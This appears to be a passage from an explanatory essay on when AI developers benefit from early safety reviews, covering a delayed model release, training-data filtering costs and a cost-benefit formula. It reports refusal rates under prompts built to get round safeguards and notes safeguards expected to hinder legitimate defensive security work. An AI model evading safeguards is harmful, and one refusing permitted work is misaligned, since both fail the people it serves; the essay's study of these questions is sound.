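OpenAI chose the first two for Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs. In tests with prompts designed to get round the model's safeguards, further safety training raised its refusal rate for disallowed hacking requests to 91.5 per cent, from 59 per cent for Sol. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interfere with legitimate work, including defensive security, more than it ultimately wanted. The late finding delayed and restricted the model's release but did not prevent it.

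Filtering the training data is the clearest case in which acting early takes less compute. The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1 per cent as much compute as training. A developer that decides to filter only after training has to repeat the whole run, which takes more than 100 times as much compute as the filtering. This happens to match the ratio often quoted for software, but here it follows from how the method works. The advantage applies only where a filter is effective, which nobody has shown for hacking.

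Whether an early review is worth holding also depends on how likely it is to find the problem. It saves money on average if

q × (L − F) > R

- q is the chance that the review finds a problem that would otherwise come to light after training.
- L is the cost of dealing with the problem late.
- F is the cost of dealing with it early.
- R is the cost of the review.

Suppose a review costs $1 million, filtering costs $1.4 million and the only late remedy is to repeat the $139 million run. The review pays for itself if q is above about 0.7 per cent. If a four-week pause costing $39 million would be enough to manage the risk, q would have to be above 2.7 per cent. These thresholds are low for a problem someone has already named, such as hazardous biology in the training data or poor weight security. But for an ability nobody has thought of, q is close to zero, and a larger L does little to justify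 the review.

The formula also leaves out harm to other people. If a thief steals the weights while the developer is still testing the finished model, the victims of the resulting attacks suffer much of the harm. Including that harm in L strengthens the case for early review, but a company that counts only its own expenses has little reason to include it.

False alarms, however, weaken the case. A reviewer who objects to a 30-day token can point to it in the diagram, and if the objection is unnecessary, the team has wasted only the work of changing one arrow and a few sentences. An objection to a training run may rest only on a forecast, and if the forecast is wrong, the company has given up a harmless and possibly very useful model.
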